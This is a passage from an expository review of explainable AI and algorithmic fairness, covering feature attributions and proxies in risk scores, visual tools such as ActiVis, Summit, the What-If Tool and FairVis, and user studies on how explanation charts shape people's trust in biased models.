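Suppose a model calculates the risk of rearrest as 20% plus 10 percentage points for each previous arrest. Two men have committed the same offences, but one lives where police patrol heavily and has four arrests, while the other has two. Their scores are 60% and 40%. If the average defendant has three arrests, a feature attribution would give arrests +10 points for the first man and −10 for the second, and race zero for both. The attribution is faithful to the model, which never receives race. But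 if most people in the heavily policed area are black, black defendants will get higher scores for the same conduct.

A non-zero attribution doesn't prove unfairness either. If the extra patrols add two arrests to a typical black defendant's record, a model could subtract 20 points from his score to compensate. Both men would then score 40%. The model would treat the same conduct alike, even though the attribution to race would no longer be zero. The law might not allow such a correction, however.

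Deck and colleagues therefore conclude that a low attribution to a protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness between groups. They add that LIME and SHAP do not account for correlations between features. Methods that trace the path from race through arrests to the score need assumptions about what causes what. People must also judge whether arrests are a legitimate reason for a high score, which attributions cannot determine.

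### Seven claims about explanation and fairness

The mistake about zero attributions is one of several that Deck and colleagues found when they reviewed 175 articles on explanation and fairness. They sorted the articles' claims into seven types and set out objections to each.

| Claim about explanations | Main caveat |
|---|---|
| They help to achieve fairness in general | Fairness has conflicting meanings, and a fully readable model can still be unfair |
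| They let people report whether a model meets a formal measure of fairness | Low reliance on a protected attribute does not show that outcomes are equal |
| They let people find the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on a definition of unfairness and on assumptions that often go unstated |
| They let people reduce unfairness | Removing a protected attribute can hurt a group for which the other features predict differently |
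| They inform people's judgement of fairness | People can draw the wrong conclusion even from an accurate explanation |
| They make people feel that a model is fair | People may feel this about an unfair model, so the aim should be for their impression to be correct |
| They let people apply their own idea of fairness to decisions | Common methods do not supply the information people would need to do so |

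Post hoc explanations can also make an unfair model look fair.

These objections are most damaging to articles that treat an explanation as proof of fairness, but they still allow more modest uses. Deck and colleagues accept that explanations can sometimes help people consider whether a feature is a legitimate basis for a decision. In Loomis's case, knowing the weight of the job question would have given the court something definite to argue about. Deck and colleagues ask researchers to specify the explanation method, the kind of fairness, how the method leads to that fairness, and who benefits. They also note that some parts of a fair procedure, such as the ability to correct a decision, require an appeal process regardless of the explanation.

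### Whether explanations are equally good for everyone

Explanations can themselves be distributed unfairly. The hybrid models, for example, gave some groups readable decisions less often than others. Deck and colleagues cite research on two other problems. Even when two groups are refused at the same rate, an explanation method may match the model less closely for one group, and members of one group may have to change more about themselves to reverse a refusal.

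*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which surveys more than 300 publications, proposes a general standard. For people who are alike in every feature relevant to the task, the explanations should follow the same pattern whatever their group:

P(E | x, a) = P(E | x, b)

Here E is the explanation, x the relevant features, and a and b the two groups. In the survey's example, two loan applicants who differ only in their group both get the loan, but the model applies different criteria to them. It counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favor of the other.

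Ferrara turns a stricter idea into a test by training a second model to predict people's group from only the feature attributions for their decisions. If the predictions are better than chance, the original model is treating the groups differently, even if it approves both at the same rate. This test could catch the proxy in the example of the two men, because +10 points for arrests would suggest one group and −10 the other, even though race itself scored zero.

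It would also flag a model that relied on a good reason that happened to be more common in one group. The survey's standard avoids this by comparing only people with the same relevant features, but someone has to decide which features are relevant. If arrests count as relevant, the two men are no longer alike, so the standard allows their explanations to differ. It doesn't allow this if only their actual offences count, but a court has no complete record of offences to compare. Another of Ferrara's methods has the same difficulty. Without access to the model, it tests whether a ranking still depends on group after accounting for relevant features.

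Even identical attributions may not be equally useful to different defendants. A defendant with a good lawyer can get more from a list of weighted factors than one who has never seen a risk score. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* calls an equal ability to understand explanations and act on them "epistemic fairness" and reports that no existing metric measures it.

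## Visual tools for inspecting neural networks and finding biased subgroups

ProPublica began its audit by choosing which groups to compare. An auditor who doesn't know which group a model harms may have to check hundreds, and a heat map of a single prediction helps little with that search. Visualization researchers approached the problem with visual analytics, which uses interactive graphics to analyse data or models too large to read directly.

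*Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning* describes how machine learning and visualization researchers differed in their approaches to interpreting neural networks in 2018. Machine learning researchers usually calculated how important each part of the input was to a prediction. Visualization researchers built interfaces in which a person could choose examples, compare them and look inside the network's layers. There had been little effort to combine the two approaches.

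In *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) surveyed both fields and found that machine learning papers often filled whole pages with explanatory images but rarely let the reader interact with them, because the main contribution was an algorithm. Attempts to visualize neural networks go back to the early 1990s, but 37 of the survey's 38 representative works date from 2014 or later.

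Researchers visualized a network most often to understand how it makes decisions and what it has learned. They also wanted to debug networks, choose between them and teach people how they work. Most tools were for developers or for people applying an existing network to their own problem. Tools for non-experts were mainly educational, such as TensorFlow Playground, where anyone can adjust a small network in a web browser. Both fields cited bias as a concern, but the survey discusses it mostly as an open problem, with a few early examples such as an interactive article about fair and unfair thresholds for granting loans.

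### ActiVis at Facebook

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) designed the tool ActiVis with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook. Some liked to follow familiar examples through a model. Others preferred to compare groups of examples, because a single example with thousands of numerical features meant little to them. ActiVis supports both approaches in the same view.

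It displays activations, the numbers that a network's neurons produce for an input. The paper illustrates this with an invented user, Susan, who has trained a network to sort questions into six categories, such as questions about numbers or places.

1. Susan sees a diagram of the network and clicks its last hidden layer, the one just before the output.
2. A grid appears with a column for each neuron and a row for each category. Darker circles mean stronger average activation. A scatter plot beside it places questions with similar activations close together.
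3. Another panel shows each question as a small square. The fill colour gives the correct category and the border gives the predicted one. Susan notices that the network mistakes many number questions for requests for a description.
4. She points at the squares to read the questions. Many begin with "What is", including "What is the diameter of a golf ball?"
5. She defines a group of all the questions that begin this way, and ActiVis adds it to the grid as a new row. The row has no clear pattern, which suggests that the network has not learned to tell different kinds of "What is" question apart. Susan decides to train models that consider longer sequences of words.

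Each group's row shows averages, which can mislead. If one question activates two neurons at 0.9 and 0.1, and another activates them at 0.1 and 0.9, both neurons average 0.5, which describes neither question. The team added the scatter plot after a researcher at Facebook asked for more detail than averages. But the plot compresses many dimensions into two, and Hohman and colleagues warn that its method, t-SNE, is sensitive to the user's settings.

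Facebook deployed ActiVis on its internal machine learning platform, where a developer could connect a model by adding three function calls. This is good evidence that the tool could handle large, real models, but there is less evidence that it led people to correct conclusions. Kahng and colleagues held a 60-minute session with each of three employees, who explored their own text classifiers. One saw that some neurons never responded and that very different texts produced similar activations, so she decided to change the training settings. The session was too short to find out whether she was right, and a long-term study was only planned.

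ActiVis users can define a group by any recorded attribute, such as being over 20, so an auditor could compare a network's activations for different groups of people. Different activations would not prove unfair treatment, however, because a network can represent two groups differently and still make the same decisions about them.

### Summit and the fish held in human hands

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) built Summit to show how a neural network recognizes a whole category of pictures. They applied it to InceptionV1, an image classifier, using 1.2 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 categories. The basic unit in Summit is a channel, a part of a layer that responds to the same feature anywhere in a picture.

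For every picture in a category, Summit records which channels respond most strongly, then counts how often each channel is among them. For each channel, it also records the five channels in the previous layer that contributed most. This produces a large graph in which the channels are points and their contributions are links. To make the graph small enough to read, Summit uses PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages by the links between them.

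The user first sees a map of all the categories, with similar ones close together. Clicking a category opens its graph, with early layers at the bottom and late layers at the top. Each channel appears as a synthetic picture of what activates it. Pointing at a channel shows ten fragments of real pictures that activate it strongly and highlights its links to other channels.

When the researchers opened the graph for the tench, a fish, they found channels for fingers, hands and people in the early layers but none for fish or water. Channels for scales and fish bodies appeared only in a middle layer, and there were none for the eyes, face or fins. They then looked at the training pictures and saw that most showed a person holding a tench. For comparison, they opened the graph for the lionfish, which people seldom hold because its spines are venomous, and found no channels for people.

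Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network uses people to recognize tench. The comparison with the lionfish supports this, but the graph shows only which channels are active and connected. A channel for hands could respond in almost every tench picture and still have little effect on the answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues settled this question for the horse classifier by cutting out the copyright tag. Covering the hands in tench pictures would be a similar test. The graphs can also include irrelevant channels. Hohman and colleagues found five that responded regardless of what the picture showed, including one activated by the picture's frame, and had to remove them and generate every graph again.

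The evaluation of Summit consists of such explorations by its own designers. They had also presented it to researchers in industry and government laboratories and discussed long-term studies. The tench example shows that the tool can reveal something surprising, but not how often other people would make such findings or how many would be true. Still, anyone with a web browser can repeat the exploration, because the designers published the system and its data.

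### Google's What-If Tool

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source program that needs only a trained model and some example data, with no access to the model's internals. The user changes the data and sees how the predictions change.

The running example compares a neural network and a simple linear model that predict from census records whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. The screen shows 500 people as dots. When the user clicks a person on whom the models disagree, a panel lists that person's details. If the user then changes the person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 and reruns the models, the network's score for a high income rises from 0.336 to 0.991.

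With another button, the user can find the most similar person who received the opposite prediction. The tool measures how different two people are by adding up their distances on each feature. For a numerical feature, the distance is the difference between their values divided by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies in the data. For a categorical feature, the distance is zero if the two people match, and otherwise it is the probability that two randomly chosen people would match on that feature.

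Suppose two people differ only in their working hours and occupation. If their weekly hours differ by 10 and the standard deviation is 12.5, the distance for hours is 0.8. If two random people have the same occupation 30% of the time, the distance for occupation is 0.3, and the total is 1.1. A different nationality would add more to the total than a different occupation if nearly everyone in the data had the same nationality.

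In the census example, the closest person with a high predicted income was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gains. This was puzzling because raising capital gains had also raised the score. A graph of the score against capital gains showed that the network had learned to associate small gains with a low income and large gains with a high one, while zero, the value for 90% of people, could go with either.

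Wexler and colleagues call the similar person a counterfactual. Unlike a counterfactual explanation as defined earlier, this is a real person in the data who may differ in several ways, and the comparison does not show which difference mattered. The woman who was refused a loan might learn something from the most similar applicant who got one, but the bank could hardly show her that applicant's records.

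Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the tool to study police searches in Boston. Using more than 150,000 records of police encounters from 2011 to 2015, they trained a linear model to predict whether officers searched or frisked the person they had stopped. As the students expected, age, gender and race mattered. But when they compared a person with the most similar person who had the opposite prediction, the two often differed only in the date, the time and the officer. The students concluded that the officer's identity was the most important feature, although they had not planned to examine it.

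This is a useful lead for anyone investigating the police, but it describes the students' model, which only imitates the officers' decisions. An officer's identity might also be a proxy for an assignment that involves more searches. The records cover only people the police had already stopped or observed, so the model could not show whether the police chose those people fairly.

The tool also compares error rates between groups and can set a separate threshold for each group to satisfy a chosen measure of fairness. In the census example, it raises the threshold for men and lowers it for women so that the model predicts high incomes for equal shares of both. The user can immediately see how this changes the error rates, but still has to choose between conflicting fairness measures.

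The best evidence for the What-If Tool comes from two bugs that users found with it. A researcher at a large technology company edited some examples and found that changing one feature had no effect on any prediction, because a programming error was keeping the feature from reaching the model in use. A software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a health measurement and found that the code for one had swapped patients' first and last measurements. The usual error scores had looked reasonable because the test data contained the same swap. In both cases the engineers confirmed the finding by checking the code, which makes this evidence stronger than a participant's impression that a tool was helpful. However, both cases are successes, and there is no count of how often people found nothing or followed a false lead.

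Wexler and colleagues also refined the tool with eight individuals and four teams at Google, who used an early version in their work for two to three weeks. Later they held a workshop for five beginners and another for more than 70 people. They had hoped to reach journalists and activists too, but the tool required a trained model and a dataset, which limited its audience to people with some machine learning experience. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) describes the tool as flexible but still requiring programming skills to set up.

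### FairVis and disparities hidden in averages

Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues (2019) designed FairVis specifically to find intersectional bias, which affects people with a combination of attributes. They cite Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Overall accuracy was around 90%, but it was nearly 100% for lighter-skinned men and as low as 65% for darker-skinned women.

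Suppose a bank's model assesses 1,000 applicants, all of whom would repay a loan. The table shows how many it wrongly refuses. The numbers are invented.

| | Under 40 | 40 or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Men | 60 of 400 (15%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Everyone | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

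The model rejects younger women and older men more than twice as often as other applicants, but an audit by sex alone or age alone would find no disparity.

To find this in FairVis, the auditor ticks "sex" and "age" in a list of features, and the tool generates all four combinations. Each subgroup appears as a line on a scale of error rates, with the average marked. Two lines would be at 40% and two at 15%. The auditor can add scales for other measures, such as accuracy or the false positive rate, and pointing at a subgroup highlights it on all of them. The auditor can also click one subgroup and point at another to compare their details side by side, including how common each true outcome is in each subgroup.

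The version of the What-If Tool that Wexler and colleagues describe can combine two features, though Cabrera and colleagues wrote that the tool did not let users explore intersectional bias. FairVis can combine any number of features, but the number of possible subgroups then becomes a problem. Five features with four values each produce 5⁵ − 1 = 3,124 subgroups if any feature can be left unspecified.

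FairVis therefore suggests subgroups as well. Before the audit, an algorithm called K-means sorts people into clusters with similar features, without looking at the model's errors. The auditor chooses how many clusters to make and can then sort them by any measure of performance. A cluster doesn't come with a definition like "women under 40", so FairVis describes it by the features on which its members agree most. It measures agreement by entropy:

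S = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of the cluster with a particular value, and the sum runs over all values of a feature. If a cluster is 99% male, the entropy for sex is −(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.06. If it is half male and half female, the entropy is 0.69. FairVis lists the features with the lowest entropy first, so "male" would appear near the top of the description of the first cluster but not of the second.

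Once the auditor has found a troubling subgroup, the tool searches for similar ones. If the auditor defined the subgroup, the tool changes one or two of its values and checks for surprising changes in performance. If the error rate is much lower for women aged 40 or over than for women under 40, age probably matters. If the rates are similar, the problem may affect a broader group.

Cabrera and colleagues demonstrated FairVis on the COMPAS data. Among the combinations of race and sex, black men had the highest false positive rate, 43%, compared with an average of about 29%. One of the suggested clusters contained 249 people, mostly white women charged with a felony, and had a false positive rate of 39%. ProPublica had found a rate of 23% for white defendants overall, so that average may have hidden a group of white women who fared much worse.

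The evidence for that group is suggestive at best. Roughly 137 of its members (about 55%) were not rearrested, and COMPAS gave around 53 of them a medium or high score. Chance alone could move a rate based on so few people by about eight percentage points in either direction. The cluster also caught the auditor's attention because it ranked fifth out of many, and some clusters will look bad by luck. An auditor who tests 100 subgroups with no real disparity, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, will wrongly flag about five. FairVis lets the user hide small subgroups, but an auditor should also check any suspicious subgroup on new data.

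In the second demonstration, a neural network predicted incomes from census data with an overall accuracy of 85%. It was almost 10 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but its precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) and recall (the share of positive cases it found) were lower for women. An audit by sex that measured only accuracy would have missed these weaknesses. Accuracy can be high for a group because nearly everyone in it has the same outcome. If 95% of a group have low incomes, a model that predicts a low income for all of them is right 95% of the time. The network was only about 71% accurate for one of the suggested clusters, which consisted mainly of married women.

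Both demonstrations follow an invented data scientist. Cabrera and colleagues did not report a user study, and they left for future work whether the suggested clusters match the groups people consider important. The method can clearly uncover disparities that averages hide, but it isn't known whether auditors find more real problems with FairVis than with a spreadsheet. *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) describes FairVis as a tool for practitioners who already understand where bias might emerge, a narrower role than its suggestions were meant to serve.

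Finding a subgroup also doesn't explain why its results differ, as the dispute over age and race in COMPAS showed. The survey *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (2023) describes CoFact, a tool that addresses part of this problem. It divides the data into people who meet a condition, people who don't but are otherwise similar, and everyone else. An auditor could use it to compare black defendants with white defendants of similar age and criminal record, and see which differences remain.

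### Grouping pictures by what the classifier relied on

FairVis needs a table of attributes, which most image collections lack. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) instead groups images by the features a classifier relied on. SpRAy grouped the horse classifier's heat maps for a similar purpose, but AttributionScanner adds an interactive display and a way to repair the model.

The system uses Grad-CAM, a heat-map method, to estimate how much each region of a picture contributed to the prediction. It then averages the network's internal representation of the regions, giving more weight to those that contributed more:

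F_W = Σ Fᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ

Fᵢⱼ is the list of numbers that represents the region in row i and column j, and Wᵢⱼ is that region's share of the heat map. Suppose a picture has two regions, a bird represented by (1, 0) and water represented by (0, 1). If the water accounts for 80% of the heat map, the weighted average is (0.2, 0.8). The picture will end up near others for which the classifier relied on water, even if they show different birds.

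K-means divides the pictures into clusters, and the system draws a mosaic with one tile for each. Each tile contains a synthetic picture of the features the classifier detects across the cluster's members. The user clicks a tile to see real examples with their heat maps, and labels the cluster as relying on a sound feature or a shortcut. The system then estimates how likely similar clusters are to have the same problem. To repair the model, the system adds random noise to the regions responsible for the shortcut and retrains it.

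Xuan and colleagues tried this on a classifier that recognized grey hair with 98% accuracy. The mosaic revealed clusters in which the classifier relied on mouths, eyes or backgrounds, as well as mislabeled pictures. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the water birds in the training pictures appear on water and 95% of the land birds appear on land.

| Waterbirds classifier | Before repair | After repair |
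|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal pictures | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy with noise over the background | 83.0% | 87.4% |
| Accuracy with noise over the bird | 82.8% | 77.9% |

Before the repair, hiding the bird hurt the classifier's performance no more than hiding the background did. Afterwards, hiding the bird hurt it considerably more, so the classifier seems to rely more on the bird. For the hair classifier, overall accuracy barely changed, from 98.03% to 98.08%, so someone who looked only at that score would have missed the improvement.

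Ten machine learning experts who had not worked on AttributionScanner tested it while thinking aloud. Eight strongly agreed that it helped to validate models. The study was larger than ActiVis's, but it didn't compare AttributionScanner with another tool, and the experts knew that the Waterbirds classifier was probably biased. The gains after retraining are more convincing because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. However, they concern a shortcut that occupies a particular region of the image, which blur does not.

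### Browsing language models and auditing hiring

Neuronpedia, a public website, is an equivalent of Summit for language models. Visitors can search for features that researchers have extracted from a model's internal representation. Each feature has a page showing the passages of text that activate it most strongly and usually a short label. Another language model writes many of the labels, so a visitor who finds a feature labelled "gender" should check the passages before concluding that it represents gender. Visitors can also type their own text to see which features respond. In May 2025, Anthropic released software that traces how features contribute to a model's next word, and Neuronpedia displays the results as an interactive graph. To test whether a feature influences a decision, researchers need to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

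An auditor could combine several of these views to examine a hiring model interactively. She might change the name on a résumé as in the What-If Tool, compare rejection rates for combinations of sex, race and age as in FairVis, and then look for features inside the model that differ between the versions of the résumé. The case studies above don't show that this would work. The auditor would also need the employer's model, a large set of applications and the applicants' protected attributes, which the employer may not have recorded. A rejected applicant couldn't run this audit herself, because she would have only her own résumé and the decision.

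## What people conclude when a biased model is explained to them

Applicants and loan officers are more likely to see a chart explaining one decision than to use the auditing tools described above. Such a chart can support accountability only if people draw sound conclusions from it. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested this with 818 people, most with little or no experience of machine learning. The better they understood a biased model, the less they trusted it. But a different chart could raise their trust even though the model was no fairer.

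### How SHAP scores add up

Two of the charts in the study display scores from SHAP, a feature attribution method that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts with a base value, the model's average prediction, and gives each feature a score φ so that

prediction = base value + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

SHAP scores a feature by how much the expected prediction changes when the feature's value becomes known. That change can depend on which other features are already known, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the features could be revealed.

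Suppose a lending model gives applicants an average score of 30%, and gives 36% to a woman who works 50 hours a week. Her expected score is 20% if we know only her sex and 50% if we know only her hours.

| Order | Change due to sex | Change due to hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sex revealed first | 30 → 20 (−10) | 20 → 36 (+16) |
| Hours revealed first | 50 → 36 (−14) | 30 → 50 (+20) |
| Average (SHAP score) | −12 | +18 |

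The scores add up to her prediction, since 30 − 12 + 18 = 36. A SHAP waterfall plot would start at 30, then draw one bar extending 12 points to the left for her sex and another extending 18 points to the right for her hours. A force plot shows the same scores as sections of a single bar.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof does not specify how to calculate the expected prediction when some features are unknown.

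In the example, suppose a man who works the same hours as the woman would score 56%. If 70% of all applicants are men, the expected score for someone who works 50 hours is 50% when averaged over all applicants. But if 90% of the people who work those hours are men, averaging over them alone gives 54%. If accounting for women's shorter hours also lowers the expected score for a woman from 20% to 18%, her SHAP scores become −15 for sex and +21 for hours. Added to the average score of 30%, they still give 36%, so a bank could defend either chart.

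### Six charts of one biased model

Kaufman and colleagues collected 26 charts from 20 tools that explain individual predictions from tables of data. They classified the charts by 27 yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether colour shows the direction of a feature's effect. They then chose six charts that covered most of these characteristics. Besides the two SHAP plots, these were:

- ELI5, a coloured table of each feature's contribution.
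- LIME, the method used on the wolf classifier, which here draws contributions as bars pointing left or right.
- Ceteris-Paribus profiles, which show how the prediction would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same. The reader has to infer how much each feature matters from how far its graph rises and falls.
- Anchors, which gives a rule, such as a range of ages and hours, within which the model almost always makes the same prediction.

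The model recommended whether to grant a loan using a person's age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. On test data it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. In this first stage, 438 people each saw the same seven scenarios with one kind of chart. Three scenarios involved men, three involved women, and the last compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex, only one of whom got the loan. The researchers standardized the order and size of the features' contributions so that they could compare the chart designs.

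Participants' comprehension score was the number of correct answers they gave about whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most and which features pushed the decision each way. For perceived bias, they said whether the model was fair, used potentially discriminating factors and relied on the right features. For trust, they rated its accuracy, its training data and their willingness to let it decide on loans for themselves and others. The table gives the average totals over all seven scenarios.

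| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People understood the model best when the chart explicitly showed each feature's contribution. The comparison is a little unfair to Ceteris-Paribus profiles, which Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge are not designed to rank features.

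Participants who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28). A statistical analysis suggested that this was because they perceived more bias. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Together, these amount to a drop of about 0.63 points of trust for each extra point of comprehension. Once perceived bias was taken into account, comprehension had no significant effect of its own.

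This is a sensible reaction to a model that approves so few women. But the same people answered all the questions, so someone who disliked the model might have called it both unfair and inaccurate. Self-interest also had a large effect. People trusted the model more in scenarios where they thought it would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 1.26, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

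### Changing the chart but not the model

To test cause and effect, Kaufman and colleagues ran three experiments with 380 new participants. Each experiment compared two versions of the survey that differed in one respect. The table shows the effect of each change as Cohen's d.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit values added to Ceteris-Paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
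| Fairer model, same chart design | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Same model, chart designed to make bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

For the second experiment, the researchers trained a model that had to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates. Its accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 81.4% for the original. People trusted it more, so a clear chart seems to help people tell a fair model from an unfair one, and it doesn't reduce trust in every model.

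The third experiment is more troubling for accountability because changing only the chart, so that it played down the bias, made people trust the same biased model more. The effect was small (d = 0.20). A random person who saw that chart would trust the model more than a random person who saw the other chart about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chart had no effect. Still, the increase was almost half as large as the one from a fairer model.

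The chart that made bias less noticeable contained more information. Kaufman and colleagues added Ceteris-Paribus graphs to it, which appeared when the user pointed at a feature, and simplified the other chart by removing its axes. A bank could add such graphs in good faith, or present them as extra transparency, and make discrimination harder to see.

The participants judged imaginary loans, and sex is a feature that many people already associate with discrimination. Some considered even the fairer model discriminatory because it used sex and age as inputs. Even a clear chart might not have alerted them if the source of bias had been less familiar, or if the model had used dozens of features instead of five.

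### Unfairness in one case and in the whole model

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested whether different explanations expose different kinds of unfairness. They trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, with race as a feature, and a second version on data they had adjusted to reduce racial bias. Each of 160 online participants saw one version and one style of explanation, and rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7.

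Two of the explanation styles were global, meaning they described the model's general behaviour. One showed the weight of every feature, and the other showed how often past defendants in each category had reoffended. The other two styles were local, meaning they concerned the particular defendant. One was counterfactual, and the other reported what had happened to identical or similar defendants. In two of the six cases, changing the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction.

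Participants rated those two cases as less fair, and the local explanations made the difference clearer. The explanation that a different race would have reversed the prediction had the strongest effect, but only on people who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of participants thought it was fair or were neutral. Dodge and colleagues give no standardized effect sizes, but their test statistics imply that whether race reversed the prediction accounted for about 40% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. The difference between that explanation and the list of weights accounted for about 3%.

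The global explanations made people who already trusted machine learning more confident that the model was fair. There was no clear evidence that these explanations were better at exposing bias in the model as a whole. Still, local explanations can't replace them. The original model used race in every prediction, but changing race reversed the prediction in only 23 test cases, all close to the threshold. Most black defendants who received a local explanation based on such reversals would therefore have seen no mention of race, even though it had raised their scores.

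### Bias through a women's college

The charts in both studies could show sex or race directly. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, examined what happens when a model uses a proxy instead. They showed 350 people profiles of loan applicants, along with predictions from a model biased against women. Some profiles listed the applicant's gender, while others listed a university, and the model penalized women's colleges. Some participants also saw a bar chart of each feature's contribution.

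Each participant judged ten applicants. The model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time, a ratio of 0.67. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of discrimination.

Charts that showed gender helped people notice the bias, but charts that showed a university did not. In both cases, people who saw charts accepted fewer women than people who saw only the predictions. Some adopted the model's bias against women's colleges. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". People's decisions were always fairer than the model's, but the charts brought their decisions closer to the model's. The charts also made people's decisions more accurate, which is not reassuring because the data contained the bias against women.

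Participants then judged ten more applicants after learning that the model failed the 0.8 test. Some also learned which universities were women's colleges. This information made the bias more noticeable to people who had charts showing universities and led them to accept more women, while lowering accuracy by about one percentage point. But their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who had received neither charts nor warnings, so the warnings seem mainly to have undone the harm from the charts.

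### Whether explanations help people override wrong predictions

Ideally, an explanation would help a loan officer accept more of a model's correct predictions and reject more of its mistakes. In most experiments, explanations instead tend to make people rely on the model more in general. In Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved their accuracy by leading them to follow the advice more often, whether or not it was correct.

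Explanations can also make people more confident without improving their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 49.8% of questions correctly after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although the explanation made them more confident. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI predictions improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

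Explanations can lead people to override a model without helping them judge when to do so. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked people to guess occupations from short biographies with the help of an AI. According to Gallaga's summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to reject the AI's recommendation when the explanation highlighted gendered words than when it highlighted words relevant to the job. These rejections were no more accurate than the others. When the highlighted words looked relevant, people relied on the AI in a way that Schoeffer and colleagues say reinforced errors matching gender stereotypes.

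*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that examples of similar cases helped people rely on an AI more appropriately than lists of influential features did, partly because the examples showed when a prediction was unreliable. In the experiment by Dodge and colleagues, people tended to rate explanations based on similar cases as the least fair. One participant objected that the model had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom barely half had reoffended. That is a good reason to doubt the prediction, and a list of weights would not have shown it. An explanation that makes people uncomfortable with a model may therefore be more useful than one they prefer.

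### A chart of the model's bias

Most of these charts explain a prediction, so people have to infer the bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) showed people a chart of the bias itself. A dashed line marked the size and direction of the model's overall racial bias, and bars showed how much each feature contributed to it.

They propose calculating a feature's contribution by shuffling its values among the people in the data and measuring the bias again:

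contribution = S − average S after shuffling

S is the gap between two groups on a chosen measure of fairness, such as the share of predicted reoffenders who do reoffend. If S is 20 points and shuffling the number of previous crimes reduces it to 8, that feature contributes 12 points.

The charts in the experiment showed simulated numbers, not results from this calculation, and the AI's advice was set to be right half the time. Forty-eight Americans, half black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women, used COMPAS records to decide whether to grant people parole. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI advice, and 32 with both advice and a bias chart. The order of the three conditions was varied.

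Daish and colleagues measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between black and white candidates, and between men and women, regardless of the direction of the difference. The last row of the table gives the average gap that chance alone would produce in people who had no bias and were right 60% of the time, close to participants' actual accuracy.

| Average gap in accuracy (percentage points) | Alone | AI advice | AI advice and bias chart |
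|---|---|---|---|
| Between races | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Between sexes | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Expected by chance | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. But someone who judges four black and four white candidates will have a 25-point gap if they make one more mistake about one group than the other. With 16 candidates of each race, the gap would be only about 6 points. The gaps would therefore have shrunk even if the charts had no effect. The researchers say a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the differing numbers of decisions. Even so, in every condition the observed gaps were no larger than chance would produce, so they are weak evidence that the charts reduced bias.

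The charts did not significantly change how often people followed the AI (58.9% of the time without them, 56.6% with them). They also made the system harder to use, lowering its average usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. The idea seems reasonable, but a better test would use a model that was actually biased and the same number of decisions in each condition.

### When the explainer chooses the chart

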